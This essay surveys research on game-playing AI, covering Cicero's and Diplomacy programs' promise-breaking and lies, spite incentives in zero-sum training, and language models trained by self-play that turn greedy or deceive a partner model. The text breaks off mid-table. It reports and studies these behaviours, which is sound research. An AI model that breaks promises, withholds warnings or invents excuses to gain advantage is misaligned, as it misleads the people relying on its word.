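Self-play worked for poker, but in Diplomacy it can produce a program that cooperates well with its copies and badly with people. Language is the clearest example, since two programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not end up with English. What a move signals can also depend on convention. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they have to judge from each other's moves who wants an alliance.

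*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested a program called DORA, which learned entirely from self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, a program trained on human games lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human games. DORA had learned a different set of conventions that worked only among players who shared them.

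Starting from a program that imitates people doesn't fully solve this, because self-play gradually pulls it away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for moving away. Their planner assumes that each player maximises

*U* = *u*(π) − λ × KL(π‖τ)

Here π gives the probability that the player chooses each possible action, and *u*(π) is the player's expected score, given what the others do. The anchor, τ, gives the probabilities predicted by a model that imitates human players. The term KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ and is zero when they match. The weight λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes that distance.

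The best strategy under this formula weights each action by its human probability times *e* raised to the power of the action's value divided by λ. Suppose that in some position people keep a promise 90% of the time and attack their ally 10% of the time, and that attacking raises the expected score by ten percentage points.

| Weight λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
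| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

A large λ therefore makes the program imitate people, while a small one makes it mostly pursue points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used a single fixed λ and found that, with a weight of 0.1, the program predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and their colleagues used a range of weights to predict other players and a very small one to choose their own program's moves. They entered two versions of this program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%, slightly below an equal share of 14%. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the program they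 would most like to cooperate with.

The penalty makes a program easier to work with, but it doesn't forbid betrayal. People sometimes betray their allies in Diplomacy, so a program that stays close to human play will sometimes do so too.

### How Cicero chose its words and moves

Unlike Diplodocus, Cicero could talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built it. They took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further to imitate players' messages, using 40,408 online games containing 12.9 million messages.

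Imitation alone would have produced plausible messages unconnected to Cicero's moves, so the researchers made each message depend on an *intent*, a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. If the intent was for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a request for that support.

To train the model this way, the researchers needed to label every human message with an intent. They couldn't use the sender's actual moves, because some senders had lied, so they trained a second model to work out which orders a conversation suggested. They removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from its training data, judging this partly by how likely someone was to complain at the start of the next turn about having been lied to.

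Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Meta trained only the model that labelled messages on that subset. That model then labelled all the messages, including the lies, with the orders their words implied. The dialogue model could therefore learn from a liar's message how to express a plan, without learning that the liar had done something else.

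The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, then chooses the best orders for Cicero. The dialogue model writes messages to fit those orders. The planner reruns every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, that contradict the plan, or that would make the plan less likely to succeed.

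Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Meta did not tell the opponents that they were playing against a program, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed.

### Where deception could come in

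| Part of Cicero | What shaped it | How it could mislead someone |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Human messages | Says things people often say, with no plan behind them |
| Planner | Training to win, held near human play | Drops a plan that Cicero has already promised to follow |
| Filter for contradictions | Comparison of messages with the plan | Misses some messages that contradict the plan |
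| Filter for strategic value | The planner's estimates | Blocks messages that would warn a victim |

The researchers tried hardest to make Cicero honest about the current turn. Even there, experts in one test judged that 7% of unfiltered messages did not fit Cicero's plan, and in another test the filter for contradictions caught about 65% of the messages it was meant to catch. Cicero's intents for later turns came from a model that imitates human conversations, not from the planner, so a promise of help next year reflected what people tend to say at such moments.

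Cicero's planner gave promises little weight. When choosing its own orders, Cicero maximised the expected score plus 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would play those orders after the same conversation. If the imitation model predicted that 99% of people would keep a certain promise and 1% would break it, the penalty for breaking it would be 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. If the planner measures value as a share of the total score, Cicero would break the promise for any expected gain above 1.4 percentage points.

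That expected gain also did not fully reflect the trust that Cicero might lose. The model that estimated the value of a position did not use dialogue, and the researchers acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its words would affect its relationships over a whole game.

Reinforcement learning can't have taught Cicero to write lies, because the self-play games contained no conversations, so no message ever earned a reward. Conversations would have taken too much computation to simulate. Cicero learned to write messages from ones people had written. Its readiness to abandon an agreement came largely from a planner that chose moves to gain points, although the human moves it learned from also included betrayals.

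The value filter chose among human-sounding messages according to whether they helped Cicero's plan. It would reject a message telling a neighbour about an imminent attack. Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, as admitting that the program would sometimes "strategically leave out information", though he said the filters removed the most extreme deception.

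### Premeditated deception or a change of plan?

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, the developer Mike Lewis wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The Conversation's early article *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* went further, claiming that Cicero always played honestly and that opponents who knew this could take advantage of it.

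The most serious of Park and colleagues' cases comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero reassured England after making the plan with Germany.

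An online essay, *we need to talk about cicero*, argues that Meta's account wouldn't excuse Cicero even if it were true. The account could be true because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so each message could in principle have matched its plan when it was sent. But an agent whose intentions last only until the next message can't make a meaningful promise, and England was misled just as badly.

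That is a fair criticism of the word "honest". Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. But "premeditated" implies that Cicero had already planned to break the promise when it made it, and the messages alone can't establish this.

Cicero's planner chose a single set of orders for the turn, which was supposed to guide its messages to every player. If those orders already favoured Germany, the dialogue model contradicted them and the filter failed to block the message. The plan might also have switched briefly to helping England. Or the filter might have let the promise through because it was conditional, and a promise to help if someone invades doesn't correspond to any particular order. A record of the intents behind each message would show which of these happened.

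None of these explanations requires Cicero to have written a lie in order to fool England. But the value filter would tend to pass messages that kept England calm and block messages that warned it, which biased the system towards the outcome that Park and colleagues found.

Their other cases have different causes. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan explains this better than it explains the North Sea case. As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and when the player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. That explanation may have been unrelated to the planner's calculation, because intents contained only orders, not the reasons for them.

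In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A plan about armies and fleets could not have produced this excuse. Human players give excuses like this, and the dialogue model had learned from them. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, which is plausible, but its training had not rewarded such excuses.

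### Games against people who knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's reputation for trickery in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The humans knew they would face a program but not which players it controlled. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false.

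The researchers also built a detector that translated messages into proposed moves and compared these with what players did. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it. They counted a player as persuaded if the player adopted a suggested move that was not in the orders they wrote before the talks began.

| Sender and recipient | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
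|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 14.4% | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | Not measured | 1.2% | 8.6% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but it broke commitments about half as often as they did. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since they correctly identified only five of the lies that other humans told them. They also became fairly good at telling which players were Cicero, and may have distrusted it for that reason. In Meta's earlier experiments without dialogue, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

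The count of broken commitments doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it avoids the argument about changes of mind. But when the researchers checked the detector, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked back no further than the previous message and couldn't recognise a false offer of a general alliance. It could easily miss a scheme spread over three conversations, like the one in the North Sea.

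People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divided both counts by all the messages that humans sent. The researchers think the difference arose because people believed Cicero held no grudges.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and its tactics seem to explain this better than its messages do. In 180 further games, the researchers had seven copies of Cicero play each other and let three of them communicate. The best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 centers more than sending random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. Copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people, so messages may help more against human opponents. Even so, Cicero probably did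 not usually win by deceiving people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

### Punishing those who break agreements

Whether betrayal helps a player win at Diplomacy depends on how the other players react. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using programs that made formal contracts about the coming turn instead of talking. Programs that could make contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not make any.

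The researchers then introduced *deviators*, programs that could break the contracts they signed. The simplest kind ignored its contracts when choosing moves. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the contract and chose the move that would benefit it most in that case. Deviators won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their contracts.

One defence was to refuse all further contracts with a program that had broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but punishing them worked better. After a betrayal, a *sanctioning* program maximised its own chance of winning minus the deviator's, rather than its own chance alone. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the programs that punished them.

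A sanctioning program is spiteful in a narrow sense, because it will give up some of its own chance of winning to reduce the betrayer's chance by more. The researchers wrote this behavior into the program to protect cooperation, so the program didn't learn it from competition.

Researchers also tuned a deviator, a program that can break its contracts, to do as well as possible against six sanctioning programs, which punish such breaches. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were weak enough. The best version honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts. Its breaches came late, on average around turn 82 of 101 in one set of games, and it won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. Overall, it won only 1% to 2% more often than the programs it played against.

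This program was disposed to break a contract whenever it gained enough by doing so, but the threat of punishment meant that it seldom did. Judged only by how many contracts it broke, it would seem almost perfectly honest. The low rate of broken commitments in Cicero's games can't establish an honest disposition either, since Cicero might break more promises if the rewards were larger.

The sanctions are also fragile. Punishing a betrayer harms the punisher too, so programs that kept learning might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning programs was close to an equilibrium but not at one. In the league where Cicero played, people couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so a betrayed player would have struggled to retaliate in the next one.

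### Language models that play Diplomacy

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game, including the negotiations, without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues describe software that presents the board as text so that any such model can play. All the models they tested broke promises of support or joint attacks most often, 60% to 78% of the time, and were more likely to keep promises to defend or stay neutral. The models were also more likely to betray neighbours than distant powers.

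These rates are shares of promises, so they can't be compared directly with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which promised nothing. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since a supporting order has to match another player's move exactly.

Nobody had trained these models to play Diplomacy, so their betrayals can't have carried over from playing it. The models may have learned what Diplomacy players do from human writing, or worked out from the rules that betrayal could help. Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 played aggressively, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was more diplomatic. As in Affonso's comparison of commercial models, the cause of this difference is unclear.

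Later language models trained on Diplomacy are more relevant to whether dispositions carry over. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to make strategic decisions in the game. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied large reinforcement learning runs in which language models learned the full game, including negotiation. In these runs, unlike in Cicero's training, a reward for winning can strengthen whatever the model wrote on the way to a win, including a lie.

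Researchers used sparse autoencoders to follow how behaviour changed during training. These break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. If some features tracked deception, researchers could check whether those features became more active during training, and whether they were also active when the model did something unrelated to the game.

One report describes the effects of such training in other settings. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Every, 2026), Alex Duffy writes that his company, Good Start Labs, trained the model Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. Afterwards, it did over 10% better on other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi, and improved on tests of customer support and industrial operations. Duffy attributes this to skills such as keeping track of context and adapting to shifting priorities.

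Good Start Labs has a commercial interest in this result because it uses games to produce training data for AI developers, as Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* explains. The result is still plausible, and it is some evidence that skills transfer, but little evidence about whether dispositions do. A customer-support agent could resolve more complaints and also mislead more customers, and a benchmark that scores completed tasks might not detect the increase in misleading answers.

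### Cicero away from the board

Nobody ran Cicero outside Diplomacy, so its record can't show whether it would have deceived anyone elsewhere. Its planner can only choose orders for armies and fleets, so, like Pluribus, it can't act outside its own game.

Parts of Cicero have skills that can serve other purposes, including protecting against deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used one of Cicero's models to estimate the value of proposed moves, in order to flag offers that were probably deceptive.

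Cicero's dialogue model began as a general language model, so researchers could ask it ordinary questions before and after its Diplomacy training and compare how often it made false promises or invented excuses. But any difference would come from imitating 12.9 million human messages, since nobody trained it to win.

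## What happens to a competitive strategy when both sides can gain?

Cicero needed allies, so its results depended on how well it suited the people it played with. A two-player poker program can use one strategy against every opponent and be sure of a minimum average result. That assurance depends on the game being zero-sum, and a program that was as cautious elsewhere could miss gains that both players wanted.

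### The guarantee, and a stag hunt

Suppose both players in a two-player zero-sum game use equilibrium strategies, and then the second player switches to a different strategy. By the definition of an equilibrium, the second player can't gain from the switch. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player can't lose from it. An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees a player a minimum average result. In Kuhn poker, a first player who uses one loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

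This argument fails when a change of strategy can hurt both players. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunters hunt stag, neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If one switches to hare, he loses 2 units and his partner loses 5. In a second equilibrium both hunt hare, and in a third each hunts stag 60% of the time. A hunter who plays the third strategy with a partner who always hunts hare averages only 1.2 units.

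In a stag hunt, hunting hare earns 3 whatever the partner does. A program would choose hare if it assumed that its partner would always do whatever hurt it most. That assumption does no harm in two-player poker, where an opponent who plays well is trying to do exactly that. But two programs that both made it in a stag hunt would earn 3 each, when they could have earned 5 each by hunting stag together.

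This could happen even if neither program were hostile and each had learned an equilibrium on its own, since one might have learned to hunt stag and the other hare. Programs trained by self-play had a similar problem in Diplomacy, where they learned conventions that other players didn't share.

### Why winning can't reveal spite

A hunter who chooses hare may be afraid of hunting the stag alone. He may also want his partner to go hungry. To separate these motives, let *x* be a player's own payoff and *y* the other player's, and suppose the player tries to maximise

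*U* = *x* − λ*y*

A player with λ = 0 is indifferent to the other. A positive λ means spite, and a negative λ means kindness. In a zero-sum game *y* = −*x*, so

*U* = *x* + λ*x* = (1 + λ)*x*

For any λ above −1, this is the player's own payoff multiplied by a positive number. Scaling all payoffs this way doesn't change which strategy is best, so all these players should play alike. Someone who cares half as much about her opponent as about herself (λ = −0.5) should bluff in Kuhn poker just as often as someone who values his losses as much as her own gains (λ = 1). You can't tell which of them is playing, even from a perfect record of wins. At λ = −1 a player doesn't mind who wins, and below that she would rather lose.

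The result also holds when payoffs add up to a fixed total other than zero, as Diplomacy scores do. With more than two players, it holds if the player feels the same way about every rival, but not if she has a grudge against one of them. The sanctioning programs in Diplomacy targeted betrayers, and an observer could see such a grudge in their moves.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a developer trains a model by rewarding its winnings in such a game, a spiteful objective and a self-interested one therefore earn the same reward. Which objective the model acquires, if either, will depend on what it was like before training and on what its network learns most easily.

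Outside the game, the two objectives lead to different choices. Suppose a hunter knows that his partner has already set off after the stag. If he joins the stag hunt, the payoffs are (5, 5), which he values at 5 − 5λ. If he hunts hare, they are (3, 0), which he values at 3. He prefers hare once λ exceeds 0.4, even though he then gets 2 units less and his partner gets 5 less.

A smaller amount of spite also matters if he isn't sure what his partner will do. He should then hunt stag only if the chance that his partner will do so is at least 3 / (5(1 − λ)).

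| λ | Value of (5, 5) | Value of (3, 0) | Confidence in the partner needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 40% |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | No level is enough |

A mildly spiteful hunter can therefore look like a self-interested one who doubts that others will cooperate. Telling both hunters that their partner has committed to the stag removes that doubt, but it reveals spite only when the spite is above 0.4.

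The prisoner's dilemma is a worse test of spite because indifferent and spiteful players both defect. With the payoffs Peysakhovich and Rand used, a player should cooperate in a single round only if λ is below −0.25. A better test offers a chance to hurt someone for no material gain, as in the experiment where people could pay to reduce another player's holdings.

One spiteful choice wouldn't establish a preference. Taylor says in *Measurement Research Agenda* that a system prefers a result if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions it believes will bring that result about.

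### Where spite could come from

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton work on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. Their *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) describes four ways that training might produce spite. A spiteful system is more dangerous in a conflict because it is less deterred by destruction that also harms its rival.

Spite can be useful as a commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is known to prefer a crash to backing down will usually make the other swerve. Training in games like this could therefore favour spite, but only if other players can recognise it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which concern for others' payoffs, whether hostile or friendly, gives a player no advantage if others can't observe it.

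A model could also learn spite as a way to score well, since in a zero-sum game lowering its opponent's payoff works just as well as raising its own. Macé and colleagues argue that many such games in training could push models towards a general wish to harm others. But because self-interest scores equally well, the algebra supports only a weaker conclusion, that these games fail to discourage spite.

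A model might instead learn spite from examples of human behaviour, without playing any game. People often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, and negotiators tend to overestimate how much of the other side's gain must be their own loss.

The remaining possibility is that a useful tendency generalises badly. For example, training might settle into a state where everyone cooperates because any defector would be punished for ever. Nobody defects, so the punishment never happens, and training doesn't correct it if it is too harsh. The model might then apply that punishment to the first person who fails to cooperate with it.

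Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could prevent any of this in a system whose goals had already gone wrong. If motives formed early in training shape a model's final goals, developers would have to predict which motives will form and how the model will combine them. If early motives don't matter, developers could still choose a less adversarial reward, but that would help only if the model adopted the goal it was rewarded for and didn't merely act as if it had. It would count against their approach if networks trained at length in mixed-motive games formed no goals that depend on whether other players get what they want.

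They suggest several precautions anyway, such as replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, filtering the human examples, and rewarding a model partly for benefiting others. The last could work only in games where both sides can gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, a bonus worth a tenth of the opponent's payoff shrinks the player's own wins and losses by a tenth, which leaves the best strategy unchanged.

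The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions an investigation of whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the total payoff is fixed, makes models spiteful, but the centre had not yet published the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Taylor £74,344 to study whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contain more behaviour that fits that goal. The earlier data are a sensible place to look because a zero-sum reward alone can't determine whether a model learns spite or self-interest.

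### Prizes for coming first

Some ways of choosing winners favour spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs occasionally get a chance to take 100 units off an opponent's score without lowering their own or being caught. If the organisers pay entrants in proportion to their scores, a self-interested entrant has no reason to do this. If there is a prize for first place, the entrant should always do it, even if it has to give up a little of its own score, because the opponent may drop below it in the ranking.

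With only two entrants, ranking them makes the tournament zero-sum, even if both could do well in the game itself. With many entrants, harming one at random helps less, because that one is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, they have good reason to treat their own match as zero-sum. Oesterheld guesses that this incentive to harm rivals has been a small problem in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt a rival without giving up much of one's own score, though more complex games may offer many.

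His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own. A program then can't improve its rank by damaging an opponent's score. This gives less information about each program, since in a tournament of 40 it would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Spectators could also undo the remedy by combining the two lists and treating the highest scorer as the real winner. To discourage them, organisers could publish the rankings without the scores, but then nobody would know whether second place was close.

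Oesterheld was writing about contests between submitted programs, but a developer who trains many agents together and keeps only the highest scorers creates the same incentive. If agents can hurt each other at little loss to themselves, a spiteful agent can do better under this selection than a self-interested one that ignores the ranking. This supports Macé and colleagues' worry more strongly than zero-sum games do. Splitting the agents into two groups would remove the spiteful agent's advantage, but it wouldn't make the agents kind, and it can't help if the game itself is zero-sum.

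### How much deception earns

A competitive player may also learn that misleading people is useful. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, measured how much a player can gain by misleading an opponent who expects the future to resemble the past. In each round, this opponent chooses whatever would have scored best against all the player's earlier moves. A pool shark exploits the same kind of expectation by playing badly until someone agrees to play him for money.

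Play counts as honest here if the player announces a fixed strategy, which may be random, and sticks to it. Unlike Park and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't count equilibrium bluffing in poker as deception. The *deception bonus* is how much more the best possible sequence of moves earns than the best announced strategy.

Ahmadi and colleagues calculated the bonus in 500 randomly generated games for each combination of settings. The average bonus was substantially larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. Giving each player more actions increased the bonus in zero-sum games but made little difference in general-sum games. They suggest this is because larger general-sum games are more likely to contain an outcome that suits both players.

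In the stag hunt, honesty can be enough to get a player the best result. If a hunter announces that he will hunt stag, his partner's best reply is to join him. The hunter then scores 5, the most he can get, so deceiving his partner would not improve his score.

But the measure includes some gains that have little to do with deception. In rock-paper-scissors, the best announced strategy is to play at random, which averages zero. A player who knows this opponent's rule can predict every move and win every round without luring the opponent into anything. A person who kept losing this way would soon change tactics. Ahmadi and colleagues themselves suggest that the opponent's predictability helps explain why the bonus grows in larger zero-sum games.

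Players can do badly even when the bonus from deception is small. In the prisoner's dilemma, this opponent defects whatever the player has done before, so deception earns almost nothing and each side ends up with 1. The opponent also never punishes a player for misleading it. People in business or friendships do punish deception, which makes it less profitable there than these figures suggest.

Testing whether a learned behavior carries over requires a setting where that behavior no longer gives an advantage. These results suggest that many general-sum games would be suitable for testing deception learned in zero-sum games.

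### Models that compete alike but cooperate differently

If skill at competition is compatible with almost any attitude to other players, models that compete equally well could still treat partners very differently. Affonso found roughly this pattern in 25 language models. They all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, but their scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.66. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma varied even more.

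The competitive games were three kinds of auction and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. Auctions aren't zero-sum between the bidders, so they can reveal something about spite. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder should bid what the item is worth to her, but a spiteful one who expects to lose should bid more, to make the winner pay more. Affonso reports that the models came close to bidding what the items were worth to them, which is some evidence against strong spite, though the test wasn't designed to measure it.

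The models also had similar success rates, between 62% and 85%, in coordination games, including the stag hunt. Some of that similarity may come from how Affonso measured it, because success at coordinating also depends on the partner, and many of the models had the same partners.

Cooperation changed a great deal between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Affonso attributes the models' shared competitive skill to the mathematics and logic in the text they all learned from, and their differences in cooperation to each developer's later training. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it.

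A single value of λ wouldn't describe these models well. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Affonso also reports that models with high cooperation rates did not generally demand less in bargaining, although Anthropic's models asked for less than OpenAI's newest ones in one bargaining game. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, which could reflect either indifference or spite.

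Newer models still differ, even when they come from the same developer. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which usually makes the pot grow. GPT-5.4-Nano took the money at almost every opportunity, while GPT-5.4-Mini was more likely to pass on some of the later turns. Most of the models passed a comprehension test more than 97% of the time, but the choices of those that did worse may partly reflect confusion about the rules.

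### Greed without zero-sum games

Language models can also learn to be selfish in games where both players would gain from cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three social dilemmas. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the options renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, two players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

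The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

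The pair earns 100 points if the player who values the coins more gets all of them, but 55 if both ask for everything and get five coins each. The winning hand changes from round to round, so over a long game both players would do better by taking turns than by always asking for everything.

Piche and colleagues had each model play against itself and rewarded each player only for its own points. They credited a move according to how much better the player did in that game than in other games with the same starting conditions. Players were therefore compared with their own results in other games rather than with their opponent's, which avoided the ranking incentive that Oesterheld describes. Even so, every model family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began by scoring more than constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection.

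The training method treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Asking for more coins always helps against a partner whose behaviour won't change, so both copies learn to do it. They don't learn that asking for more trains the other copy to be greedy too.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them little, since the partner was going to ask for everything too. With the same game and reward, a small Qwen model learned to deceive a different partner, a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B set to reason only briefly. Within about 50 training steps, the small model had begun to exploit its partner. For instance, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

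None of these games was zero-sum, so a model doesn't need adversarial training to become selfish. Selfishness learned this way may also spread. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, found that a model trained to exploit a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma became more selfish in other tests. So if a model trained on poker later treats its partners badly, an experimenter can't assume that the zero-sum game was responsible, because rewarding the model only for its own payoff might have been enough.

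### Teaching a model to reciprocate

An obvious remedy is to reward each player for the pair's total points, which amounts to setting λ to −1. Models trained this way did almost perfectly with each other, but greedy models took advantage of them. Piche and colleagues preferred a method called Advantage Alignment, which rewards a player for helping its partner only when things have been going well. In simplified form, the credit for a move is

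(own gain) + β × (own recent gains) × (partner's gain)

Here a "gain" is how much better a player does than expected, and β sets the strength of the effect. The formula favours moves that help the partner when the player's recent gains are positive, and moves that hurt the partner when they are negative. In effect, λ is negative after good rounds and positive after bad ones.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, where 50 each is the most that a pair can average.

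| Player | Partner | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on total points | Trained on total points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on total points | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on total points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

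The reciprocating models gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. They also took some advantage of partners that never retaliated. A new model trained to maximize its reward against a fixed reciprocating model learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried it on a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires information about how well the other player is doing, which a developer may not have if that player belongs to a rival company.

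Teaching a model to hurt partners after bad rounds also risks teaching it to value the punishment itself, which Macé and colleagues would count as a form of spite. Punishment can instead serve as a deterrent, as in one game where a reciprocating model punished a greedy partner and returned to cooperation once the partner did. Taylor lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. A prisoner's dilemma between two reciprocating models would rarely help answer this, because neither has anything to punish if both keep cooperating.

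## What do language models trained to win take to other tasks?

Researchers who train language models on competitive games often hope that learning to win will also make the models better at reasoning about mathematics or computer code, and several experiments suggest that it does. A model could also bring the way it behaves in a game to other tasks, but far fewer experiments have looked for that.

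### A model that plays both sides

*SPIRAL* uses three short text games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn poker is played with three cards, and players can bluff because their cards are hidden from each other. In the negotiation game, two players propose trades of wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently.

One model plays both sides. On each turn, it reads the state of the game and which player it is, writes out some reasoning and then gives a move. At the end, the winning side receives 1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Nobody grades the reasoning or the individual moves. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text it wrote as the winner and less likely to produce the text it wrote as the loser.

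Some sides of a game are easier to win from than others, so a raw result is a poor measure of how well a player did. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracts that average from each new result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.2, a win from that side counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The second player then averages −0.2, so a win from that side counts as 1.2. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

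The negotiation game is the most interesting of the three for studying cooperation. Because the players value the goods differently, a trade can make both richer. But their rewards always add up to zero, so training can never reward both players for a good deal, or favour self-interest over spite. Unlike the training of the Diplomacy program Diplodocus, *SPIRAL* also applied no penalty when the model drifted from its earlier behaviour, so nothing in the reward would have stopped other habits from changing.

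### How much reasoning improved

*SPIRAL* tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, some copies of the models learned to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model instead of playing themselves. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
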